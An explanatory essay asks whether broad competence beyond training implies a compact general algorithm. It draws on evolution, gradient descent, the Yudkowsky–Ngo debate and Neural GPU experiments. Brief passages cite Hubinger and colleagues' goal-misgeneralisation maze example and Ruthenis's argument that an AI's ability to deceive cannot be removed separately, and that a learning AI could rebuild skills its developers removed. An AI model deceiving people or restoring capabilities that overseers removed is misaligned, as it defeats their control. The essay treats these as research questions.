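# Does Broad Competence Beyond Training Imply a Compact General Algorithm?

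## The question, and the difference between a training process and what it produces

People build rockets, although natural selection never rewarded their ancestors for building one. Those ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet people have now flown faster than a peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and gone deeper into the sea than a sperm whale. These examples come from *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *general intelligence*, makes the same point by comparing humans with animals that build. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human who has watched both can imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

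Suppose a process of trial and error rewards success at a few tasks and produces something competent at many more. Does this broad competence probably come from one simple mechanism that works almost everywhere, or could it come from many separate mechanisms, or from culture and training data?

The question applies to AI systems as well as to people, because engineers produce those systems by an automated kind of trial and error too. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between several things that might be simple. A very simple process can produce something complex.

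### How trial and error improves a learner

Here, a learner is anything with adjustable internals whose performance at a task can improve as those internals change. The *search process* is whatever produces the learner by trial and error or small corrections. The *learned mechanism* is what the search process leaves inside the learner, which the learner then uses to perform tasks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw much the same distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using a bottle cap as an example. A human searched through possible designs to find one that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, so the character of a search process is a poor guide to that of the thing it finds.

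Gradient descent is the search process behind most modern neural networks. A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic whose outcome depends on a set of adjustable numbers, mostly called weights. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) uses a cartoon network with 42 weights and 10 further numbers called biases. The network takes in an example and returns an answer. Square the difference between each number in that answer and the correct one, add up the squares, and the total *E* measures how badly the network did. *E* depends on all 52 adjustable numbers, so for each number *w* one can work out how steeply *E* would rise if *w* rose a little. The training program then moves every number a small step the other way:

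*w* → *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is the slope and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions with many examples, the error is usually much lower. Backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network. A network that matches its training examples too exactly gets worse at new examples, a problem called overfitting.

For many tasks nobody can supply the correct answer at each step, so reinforcement learning uses a score instead. In one standard exercise, which Midler and Vazquez (2026) used in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a network pushes a platform left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns a point for every moment the pole stays up. The score doesn't show which pushes helped. The network tries different pushes, often partly at random, and the algorithm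 changes the weights to make pushes that tended to precede high scores more likely. It often uses gradient descent to make these changes, so the two methods overlap, with "reinforcement learning" describing the kind of feedback and "gradient descent" the kind of correction.

Natural selection has no slopes to follow. Animals differ in traits they inherit, some leave more offspring than others, and the traits of the successful become a little more common. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, spells out how this fits together with learning. A generation is born, its members learn all their lives, they die and their learning dies with them, and only then does selection slightly shift the balance of traits in the species. If a brain makes two small updates a second, Pope reckons, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, during which selection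 gets to take one step. (Humans also hand some of their learning on through culture, which matters a great deal in the human case.)

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained in a stage called pretraining. Engineers gather a large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the error, and gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. Pretraining consists of repeating this step over trillions of tokens. Engineers don't specify what the model should learn from the text, but a model that can do a little arithmetic will predict the next token of a worked sum better than one that can't. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy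 — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), called the resulting knowledge "a hazy recollection" of internet documents, since training compresses some 15 trillion tokens into a few billion numbers. Later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning, build on the pretrained model.

### Three things that might be simple

Someone who says the secret of intelligence is simple could mean the search process, the learning rule it produces, or the knowledge the learner ends up with.

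In a human, the search process is natural selection, which can be stated in a few sentences. The learning rule is the brain's way of changing with experience. Nobody has written it down, but the genome limits how much of it can be inborn. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives an upper limit of 6 billion bits for human DNA, or about 750 megabytes, and most of that is redundant or has nothing to do with brains. The knowledge is everything an adult knows and can do, including, in Lillicrap and Kording's example, knowing that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them. People know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and no short formula generates what they know about each.

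The boundary between learning rule and knowledge is blurry in animals. As Karpathy pointed out to Patel, a zebra foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is similarly innate, and that the genome encodes it in compressed form because a brain's full wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to list. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes evolution as an outer loop and learning as an inner loop, connected by a small genome. The genome therefore passes on both ways to learn and things an animal needn't learn.

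Still, a search process can improve how quickly a network learns without improving its skill before training, and Midler and Vazquez built a toy case in which this happens. They let each network in a population train briefly on a task by gradient descent and scored it on how well it did afterwards. The best scorers became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights that the parents had *before* training, with some random noise added. After 2,000 generations on a pole-balancing task, networks with the inherited weights and no further training lasted about 5 steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than a network with random weights. On another task, matching animals and plants to their attributes, 4,000 generations of selection cut the training that a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The learning procedure was gradient descent throughout, so selection had improved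 the starting weights. The journal's own assessment calls the evidence incomplete, and the networks are tiny, but one example is enough to show that this is possible.

A language model's training code, its weights, and what it computes while reading a prompt (the text a user gives it) are three different things. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed that a model can pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the paper describes it as an "inner loop" that runs inside the outer loop of training. In one test, models had to remove random symbols from a word, and larger models gained more from seeing solved examples.

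How much a model learns during in-context learning is open to dispute. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, suggests viewing in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge the model already has. Karpathy gives it a bigger role. He told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things: it picks up knowledge, and it builds little algorithms inside the network, including the ones that do in-context learning. He would like researchers to learn how to remove the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". A small core would be a good candidate for a *compact general algorithm*, meaning one mechanism with a short description that produces most of a model's performance across many different tasks. But he was describing a research aim, and nobody had extracted such a core and measured it.

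Because the weights hold both facts and procedures, they don't correspond neatly to any single level of human evolution or learning, and people draw the comparison differently. Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution and the trained network with a brain, but call this only an "evocative analogy". Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers to compare evolution with the engineers, the genome with the training code, a lifetime of learning with a training run, and a thinking adult with the trained model.

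| Level | Human | Language model, if training is like evolution | Language model, if training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search process | Natural selection | Gradient descent, run by the training code | The engineers' own trial and error |
| Learning rule | The brain's way of learning | Whatever in the weights lets the model adapt to a prompt | The training code |
| Knowledge | An adult's skills and facts | Facts in the weights, plus what the model works out from the prompt | The trained weights |

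The choice changes what the rocket is evidence of, because whether a task counts as new depends on the learner. A rocket is very new compared with the tasks that natural selection rewarded, but it isn't new to an engineer who has spent years on physics, machines and other people's rockets. Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs" of one system on different data, so modern behaviour doesn't show what a system trained in one environment does when someone moves it to another. Similarly, in machine learning, *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes training setups in which every task is new to the inner learner, even though the outer process trained on exactly that stream of new tasks.

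All of this is consistent with selection having found something simple and general, but it means that any such thing is more likely to be a way of learning than a way of building rockets.

### A short program can have a large and untidy result

Karpathy's program microgpt trains and runs a small language model in about 200 lines of Python, without outside libraries. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes the note at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The algorithm is short, but language models are still not among the best understood objects in engineering, so a simple search process does not necessarily produce something simple.

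A short training program need not produce a simple network, and Lillicrap and Kording explain why. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its knowledge is held in millions of weights, and a person can inspect every one of them without being able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. The extra information came from the world, through the training data. Where the world is simple, the result can be simple too. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has found such a short set of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. As of 2019, networks that classified photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, had not been compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions made no sense to a human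 reader.

Lillicrap and Kording go further and expect broad systems to be harder to compress than narrow ones. Humans can both play Go and recognise cats, so a description of a human has to cover both abilities. This argument seems right about total size, but it is weaker against the idea of a compact general algorithm, because a short procedure could sit inside an enormous store of facts and still account for most of the system's success on new problems.

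A network's large size is also poor evidence that it lacks a compact algorithm. A printed table of every product of two numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, but one line of instructions could replace it. A network with billions of weights may or may not compute its answers by a rule that short.

### Alice and Beth

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* gives an example of how two learners can do the same things but differ internally. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs. To reach the hardware store, she turns left on Third Street, left again at the second stoplight, goes two more blocks and turns right into the parking lot. She learns the routes to the grocery store and to her office separately. Beth studies a map until she has memorised it.

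For weeks, nobody could tell Alice and Beth apart by whether they reach their destinations. Alice may even be quicker, since she doesn't have to plan. But she will struggle when she has to drive somewhere new without directions. Beth can manage that, and she can also find a way around rush-hour traffic or try to lay out the streets of another town. The amount they have to remember also grows differently. A town with 50 places worth visiting has 2,450 possible trips between them, and Alice has to memorize each trip she makes, while Beth only has to learn the streets once.

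Something similar can happen to a machine. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward in training. The two rules lead to different behavior only in a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about what such a program aims at than how able it is, but the difficulty is the same. When two rules agree on every training case, performance on those cases can't show which one the program learned.

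Beth's map alone doesn't make her general, because it covers one town and is useless in the next. But she can take with her the habit of learning maps, which belongs to the learning rule. This fits the essay's advice about judging generality: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns."

Reaching a new destination doesn't settle the matter either. Alice knows the way from her house to the grocery store. If she also knows a route from there to the library, she can join the two and drive from home to the library on her first try. With enough routes and some skill at joining them, she could get nearly anywhere in town, and a person who saw her only when she arrived would probably think she had a map.

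## The argument from broad competence to a compact algorithm

Inferring a simple core of intelligence from the Moon landing is a guess of the same kind as inferring Alice's map from her arrival, and it takes five steps:

1. The search process rewarded success at a limited set of tasks.
2. The learner it produced succeeds at many tasks that it never rewarded.
3. The search process can't have selected those extra skills one by one, so they are by-products of something it did select.
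4. Something that serves so many unlike tasks is probably one mechanism.
5. Search by small steps finds simple mechanisms first, so this mechanism is probably simple.

If all five steps are right, the learner probably contains a compact general algorithm. The best-known defenders of this sort of argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, and Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong. None of them sets it out as a list, and they rely on different steps. Yudkowsky gives a short version in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and that this is why humans can walk on the Moon.

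### Where the steps are open to dispute

The first three steps are fairly safe to accept for humans. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, observes in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that human brains evolved under no selection pressure to do astrophysics or category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Soares similarly notes that humanity didn't need many generations of killing off the least successful rocket engineers before it reached the Moon.

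This argument needs two qualifications. First, the tasks that natural selection rewarded were more varied than the usual examples suggest. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) points out that besides fleeing lions and chipping spears, our ancestors had to predict and influence one another. Second, engineers did some of the one-by-one selection that step 3 rules out for genes. They built rockets, many of which exploded, kept what worked and taught it to the next engineers.

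The first two steps are weaker for language models. Their training text covers physics, law, poetry and many other subjects, so training rewarded much of what they can do. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains their apparent ability to pick up new skills as retrieval, in which the model retrieves and reuses some of the millions of small functions it memorised in training. The textbook's example of what happens outside the training data is an image classifier that was never trained on sofas and labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard.

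The argument depends most on step 4. The earlier steps establish that rocketry is a by-product of something, but not whether that is one thing or fifty. John Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, writes that evolution packed the human mind with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an exchange on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, expects no "wonder algorithm" in AI, "just better and better gadgets".

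Step 5 is also disputed. Tooby and his colleague Leda Cosmides, whom Yudkowsky's 2002 paper quotes with approval, held that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build in principles that are "simple and general". *AGI Ruin* defends the step by arguing that reality "hits back". A learner with a false belief makes bad predictions, and gradient descent corrects the belief. *AGI Ruin* also holds that there is more or less one right answer to what the environment is like and how to find out about it, so even a crude search pushes learners towards that answer. Such correction is a good reason to expect accurate beliefs, but a weaker reason to expect any particular way of computing them. Some researchers instead support the step by appealing to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to favour simple functions.

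### Red cars, blue cars and handaxes

In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated Yudkowsky in writing, and they kept returning to what different skills have in common. Yudkowsky recalled a point he had once made against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many domains. Humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and they design cars anyway.

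This is good evidence against a dedicated organ for car design, but it doesn't show how many organs take part. Someone designing a car pictures shapes, remembers other cars, does arithmetic and argues with colleagues, and each of those activities could have its own organ.

In his other car example, Yudkowsky says you can't easily build a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because whatever pattern gradient descent finds for the first task will nearly fit the second. That is surely right, but colour has nothing to do with driving, and the argument needs the same to hold for tasks that look nothing alike. Yudkowsky thinks it does, and that people reuse their reasoning about chipped handaxes and about other humans when they prove theorems. He told Ngo that anyone who doesn't know what theorem-proving takes will imagine mental abilities to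 be more separate than they are.

Ngo answered that ignorance also biases us in the opposite direction, because we tend to lump different human abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any mind that sees must also hear. Neither had a way to tell which error is larger, so the debate left open how much the abilities to make handaxes and prove theorems have in common.

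Yudkowsky calls the widely shared patterns deep and the others shallow. He admitted he had had little luck explaining what the deep ones are, but he accepted as a rough test that a system made of shallow patterns should fail on an example slightly outside its training data. He started to illustrate this with a model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. Then he conceded that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had shown that those two abilities are close together.

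He put GPT-3 among the shallow systems. It was an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", he wrote, and very unlike what natural selection built in humans. He suspected that adding more layers to such models wouldn't by itself produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. (Later models don't test that guess cleanly, because their developers added other kinds of training as well as size.)

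GPT-3 is awkward for the argument because it was remarkably broad for its time, and if that breadth came from shallow patterns, then breadth doesn't require deep ones. Yudkowsky also counted GPT-3 as evidence for his own side, since it generalised further, with a simpler architecture, than he had been willing to argue against Hanson. He can hold both that GPT-3 learned shallow patterns and that it supports his side, but only because the simple architecture is part of the search process, while the shallow patterns are part of the mechanism that the search found.

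Ngo agreed that GPT-3 counted against Hanson. He also took it as evidence that a system can have some abilities without others, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks while barely pursuing goals. He imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments that last hours or days. It might reason very well and still lose track of what it was doing after a month, because its training had never required long-term memory. In reply, Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained with a window of about 380 tokens and went on to work with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised even by a factor of a hundred, which is roughly the difference between several hours and a month.

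Another of Ngo's replies gives a reason for humans to be more general than trained networks. The genome is a narrow bottleneck between generations, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew. Ngo argued that with a wider bottleneck, individual humans would be much worse at new tasks, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, since each training step keeps nearly everything that earlier steps put into the weights. So even if selection did find a compact way of learning in humans, AI training lacks part of the pressure that produced it.

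In a second conversation, Ngo told Yudkowsky that a deep theory of intelligent agency should have made predictions that came true. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence and said there were only two major cases to learn from, natural selection and humans. Ngo replied that, with only two cases, the lack of any successful prediction about them was a major omission. Ngo has the stronger argument, because the Moon landing is the fact the theory is meant to explain, so it is a poor test of the theory.

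### The attractor well and the universal computer

Soares describes good capabilities as an "attractor well". In his view, many different kinds of training teach a learner the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so learners that start far apart slide towards the same place. He says a "simple logical structure" underlies those lessons, and compares it to arithmetic, where a few laws cover everything that can happen when four people pool their bags of apples and two people divide them up. He adds that a learner can do impressive things without sliding far into the well, and that humans haven't slid far.

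Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing, and supports this with two analogies. The first is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A few simple rules are enough to give a system this ability, but a system that narrowly misses the requirement can't carry out every such computation, however fast it runs. The second is probability theory, where a short list of reasonable demands on consistent reasoning leaves only one set of rules for handling uncertainty. Ruthenis concludes that some abilities are all-or-nothing and that the structure of reality may allow only one way of having them. General intelligence would be one of these abilities, and a system that had it would quickly arrive at good rules of thumb in an unfamiliar environment without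 much trial and error.

These analogies make a compact general algorithm more plausible, but they are weaker evidence that people have one. As a commenter under the post observed, the bar for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Even Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes according to eight tiny rules, is Turing-complete. Ordinary computers were Turing-complete decades before anyone got them to recognise a cat, and the work in between went into finding the right programs. Probability theory has a similar problem. Its rules are short, but thirty yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of answers, and no one can weigh them all. Practical reasoners take shortcuts, and a shortcut that works for weather forecasting may be useless in poker.

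### A simple explanation and a simple mechanism

In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", which seems to be the opposite of what he argued twenty years later in *AGI Ruin*. He blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence, a habit he called "physics envy". The human cortex has 52 distinct areas on each side, and he compared such parts to organs. A heart isn't a device for catching prey, but an animal can't catch prey without one. On this view, breadth comes from many specialised parts that depend on each other, rather than from one algorithm or a collection of separately useful tools. His account of how general intelligence evolved also conflicts with step 5. He held that our ancestors accumulated complex systems that lacked general intelligence, until all the pieces were in place for it to arise by accident.

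The two positions are closer than they look. *AGI Ruin* attributes simplicity to whatever explains *why* complicated machines work. In the second conversation, Yudkowsky said that the human brain is large "but the coherence in it is simple". He also told Ngo that people contain bits and pieces which together imperfectly resemble a pure pursuit of outcomes. None of this requires the brain to contain a small component that produces this coherence. An abacus, a pocket calculator and a child who knows the times tables all follow the same few laws of arithmetic but have no part in common. One could accept Soares's logical structure and Yudkowsky's coherence and still believe that the brain runs on hundreds of special-purpose mechanisms. The conclusion about a compact algorithm requires both the mechanism and the reason for its success to be simple.

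Yudkowsky and Soares have since been more cautious. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from their book's website, grants that generality comes in degrees and that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. It describes "mental gears" that people can reuse in many situations. Elsewhere on the site, they answer *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* with "Yes, but there's substantial overlap." Several gears with substantial overlap would be consistent with a toolbox account.

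Their example from AI is the step from Deep Blue, a chess computer that couldn't play checkers, to AlphaGo. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm broke records in chess, and the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games. But DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, trained a separate network for each game. Only the training method carried over from Go to chess, so we learn something from the example about simple search processes but very little about what they produce inside a network.

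### How far breadth should shift the odds

We can restate the argument as a comparison between two hypotheses. Let *C* be the hypothesis that a learner's competence comes from a compact general algorithm, *T* the hypothesis that it comes from a toolbox, and *B* the observation that the learner is broadly competent. If *C* and *T* are the only options, Bayes' rule gives

P(*C* | *B*) = P(*B* | *C*) · P(*C*) / [P(*B* | *C*) · P(*C*) + P(*B* | *T*) · P(*T*)]

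Suppose breadth has a probability of 0.8 under a compact algorithm and 0.2 under a toolbox, and we start undecided. Seeing breadth then raises the probability of a compact algorithm from 50% to 80%. If the toolbox figure is 0.6 instead, it rises only to about 57%. The table also includes a reader who initially thinks a toolbox is three times as likely as a compact algorithm. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

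| Starting probability of a compact algorithm | Chance of breadth under a toolbox | Probability after seeing breadth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 57% |
| 25% | 0.2 | 57% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 31% |

So a lot depends on how surprising breadth would be if the learner had only a toolbox. Ruthenis himself gives a reason to think it wouldn't be very surprising. When a language model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, although that word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a module with one slot for a variable's name and another for its value. This module sits below one for solving equations, which sits below one for mathematical reasoning, and there are similar trees of modules for physics and philosophy. He regards this as adaptation along lines fixed in advance, and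 therefore as less than general intelligence. Yet he also thinks the trees in the best models are so extensive that it is very hard to find a problem they don't cover. If that is possible, 0.2 looks too low.

Simple counting supports the same conclusion. A hundred tools, taken three at a time, make 161,700 combinations. Most would be useless, so there has to be a *composer*, a procedure that chooses and combines tools for a new task. If the composer were short and produced most of the competence, the toolbox account would be a version of the compact-algorithm account.

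Rockets, deep-sea diving and category theory together are only slightly stronger evidence than rockets alone, because a species that can build rockets will probably manage category theory too, whichever account is right. If each feat were treated as a separate observation that multiplied the odds by four, as the first pair of numbers implies, the total would be 64 to 1, but this would count much of the same evidence three times.

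There are also more than two hypotheses. A third is that breadth comes mostly from culture or training data. If all three start out equally probable, and breadth has a probability of 0.8 under a compact algorithm and 0.6 under each of the other two, the compact algorithm ends up at 40%. That makes it the most likely of the three, but still more likely false than true.

### Why small networks didn't find it decades ago

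A simple mechanism that helps with nearly everything should be easy to find and worth finding early. One of the small neural networks that researchers trained in the 1990s should have learned it. Programmers might also have expected to find it, and to use the same few lines of code for sorting lists, running calculators and recognising images. Steps 4 and 5 therefore seem to predict two discoveries, neither of which happened.

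A reader raised this difficulty in the comments on Ruthenis's post, asking what we should expect to observe if the threshold for generality were so low that networks from around 1995 had already crossed it. Ruthenis agreed that people would have discovered an algorithm useful to such small networks by hand long ago. He thinks the algorithm is useful only when it can draw on a large stock of rules of thumb and a complicated *world model*, an internal representation that predicts how the environment responds to actions. A simple problem doesn't need such an algorithm, and a small network does better to learn a narrow trick.

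In a village with three places to visit, there are only six possible trips, and Alice's method is less trouble than Beth's map, but in a town the size of theirs the map is less trouble. A small network with one simple task is like a driver in the village.

Ruthenis also gave an example of the algorithm at work, in which you have lost all memory of noughts and crosses. Someone explains the rules and tells you that in an hour you will play against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win comfortably without needing to practise by trial and error. You could see from the rules alone that the centre square is a good choice, since it lies on four of the eight winning lines. This takes a mind that can already represent boards, turns and opponents, which is why Ruthenis thinks the planning algorithm and the rich world model depend on each other.

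I find nothing wrong with this as an answer to the objection, but it is expensive for the wider argument.

It requires dropping most of step 5. If the algorithm is useful only once a rich world model and many rules of thumb are in place, the search process finds those complicated things first and the simple algorithm later, much as in Yudkowsky's account of 2002.

The answer also leaves open a different explanation of human achievement. The same reader suggested that other animals may run the same algorithm on poorer content, and that language and culture gave humans better content. Ruthenis accepted that animals might have the algorithm, but argued that planning with a concept one has only heard described takes more than experience. An animal, he said, learns what a fruit is and whether it is good by eating it. But an animal without language can't receive a description, so its failure to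 use one is weak evidence about its ability to plan.

The argument is also hard to test. Unless someone specifies how rich the world model has to be, a defender can say of any network without the algorithm that its world model was not rich enough.

### Abrupt gains and inseparable skills

Proponents expect a compact algorithm to have two consequences for AI: ability will arrive abruptly, and dangerous skills won't come apart from useful ones.

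Soares calls the abrupt change a "sharp left turn", the point at which systems begin to work really well far outside their training. He notes that the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity achieved by living things rose sharply when humans came along. Ruthenis compares the change to grokking, in which training gradually builds a mechanism inside a network and performance jumps once the mechanism is complete.

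Compactness alone doesn't imply a jump, because a short algorithm can start out weak. Ruthenis accepts that a newly formed general component might have little computing power at first, and that older habits might often override it. *Homo sapiens* spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after reaching modern brain size. Abrupt gains can also happen without any such algorithm, when small improvements in separate skills combine. Suppose a job has ten steps, each requiring a different skill, and one mistake ruins it. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on the whole job from about 35% to about 90%.

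The human jump may have had a cause of that sort. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises Pope's account, in which the jump came when learning began to compound across generations instead of being lost with each one. AI training doesn't repeatedly erase the weights, so it has no comparable loss to recover. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, attributes the abruptness to the fact that evolution wasn't aiming at such abilities, whereas AI developers are. Gains in AI could still be sudden for other reasons, and the LessWrong entry *general intelligence* rejects the inference that a continuum of generality rules out a sharp jump.

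Ruthenis argues that skills are inseparable in the sense that nobody can remove an AI's ability to deceive while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology, because both use the same algorithm. This is most convincing for a system that keeps learning. If someone tears the north side of town off Beth's map, she can't plan a route there today, but she can drive over and redraw it. Similarly, an AI that can build new skills could rebuild one that its developers had removed. But this follows from its ability to learn, and a large toolbox with a good composer might do it just as well.

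Others on the same side of the debate claim less. Bensinger suspects that people could in principle build a narrow system that matches experts in one hard science and lacks the machinery for the others, but he expects them to find general systems first. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his model of intelligence doesn't rule out a shallow mind that proves a famous conjecture through sheer breadth of memory and depth of search. On that view, such a proof isn't enough to show that a machine has a deep mechanism.

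Skills can also be hard to separate on a much smaller scale. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper cites a suggestion, based on patients who lose several abilities together, that people also use the brain's face-recognition machinery to acquire other very fine visual expertise. If so, damage to that machinery will tend to harm both abilities, though the machinery may play no part in arithmetic or speech.

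## What counts as competence beyond the training distribution

The argument from breadth starts with a learner that succeeds at tasks far from its training. Driving a blue car after practising on red ones is in some sense a new task, and so is building a rocket when your ancestors chipped stone, but only the second is surprising. Before we can treat breadth as evidence about a mechanism, we need to know how much the tasks differ from training, and in what ways.

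The *training distribution* is the range of situations a learner met in training, together with how often it met each one. A *distribution shift* is any difference between those situations and the ones in which someone later tests the learner. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, give the standard formal version. Let *h* be the learner, *x* a problem, *y* its correct answer and ℓ a measure of how wrong the learner's answer is. Its average error on a distribution *D* is

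R_D(*h*) = E[ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

A learner generalises *out of distribution* if its average error on the test distribution is close to its average error on the training distribution. Because these are averages, a learner can meet this definition while failing completely on some rare kind of input.

### Four ways for a task to be new

Suppose a learner has practised adding numbers of up to three digits, and has separately practised multiplying them.

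| What changes | Example | What success would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | The same sums in another typeface | Reliance on the old typeface |
| Length or size | Adding two 20-digit numbers | A memorised list of answers |
| Combination of familiar parts | 3 × (17 + 25) | A separate, sealed-off mechanism for each task |
| The rules | 27 + 15 in base eight, where the answer is 44 | A mechanism that can only do ordinary arithmetic |

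The categories overlap, since a 20-digit number is also a new combination of familiar digits, but they bear on the mechanism in different ways.

If a learner still gets sums right after the typeface changes, we learn little about how it does them, because almost any method would still work. Failure is more informative. For example, when the image classifier mentioned earlier labelled a leopard-print sofa a leopard, the mistake showed that it had been relying on the spots.

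Adding long numbers is a better test than adding short ones. A learner could memorise every sum of two short numbers, but there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, which is too many to memorise, so a learner that adds those correctly must have some procedure. That procedure may only work for addition. A pocket calculator, for example, has a compact algorithm for addition but not a compact general algorithm.

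Success with new combinations shows that the learner can use its parts separately and join them somehow. A toolbox with a composer would also succeed, as Alice did when she joined two routes she knew.

Competence with new rules comes closest to the kind the argument depends on. If the general mechanism is a way of learning, a learner that has it should be able to apply an unfamiliar rule once someone explains it. But as with the engineer and the rocket, the rule has to be new to the learner, and some programmers already know base eight.

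### Having a skill and acquiring one

François Chollet sorted generalisation into degrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). *Local* generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as new photographs of cats. *Broad* generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks, as a robot would if it could enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. *Extreme* generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones, and Chollet's examples are biological.

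He also distinguished tasks new only to the system from tasks also new to its developers. If an engineer anticipates base-eight sums and writes a routine for them, the program's success on its first one is evidence of the engineer's foresight.

Chollet's larger complaint was that tests of skill can't measure intelligence, because a developer can produce as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. Suppose one player reaches a certain standard at a new board game after 50 games and another reaches it after 5 million. They now have the same skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, provided both started with similar knowledge.

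*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, accepts this efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to it. That objection matters less here because, however we define intelligence, learning dissimilar tasks quickly is better evidence of a general way of learning than a high score after unlimited practice. It doesn't show that the way of learning is simple, since a large stock of built-in tricks could also make learning quick.

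### The Neural GPU

Addition follows a rule short enough for children to learn, so it is a good test of whether a network has found the rule. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network with about 30,000 adjustable numbers to add and to multiply in binary. Their network design, the Neural GPU, writes the whole problem into a row of cells and then repeatedly updates every cell from its near neighbours. It uses the same learned rule everywhere and takes more steps for longer problems.

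The networks trained on numbers of up to 20 bits (about a million). The best ones made no errors on any test, including tests with 2,000-bit numbers, which have about 600 decimal digits. A more conventional network with nearly seven times as many parameters got 73% of 25-bit additions right and none of the 100-bit ones.

This result ruled out a memorised table. But the engineers had built in part of the ability to handle length by making every cell follow the same rule. Even with this design, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks at a time, with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few could handle 2,000 bits.

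In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) searched for inputs that made the model fail. Their networks got more than 99% of long random additions entirely right, but failed when a carry had to travel far, as in 999,999 + 1. The chance that a carry travels *k* places in random binary numbers is about 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 places that is roughly one in a million, so random examples almost never include such a carry, in training or in testing. Networks typically failed on binary carries longer than about 20 places. When hard examples were added to the training data, the networks usually handled a carry of 20 places, the longest that fits in a 20-digit training number, but not one of 30.

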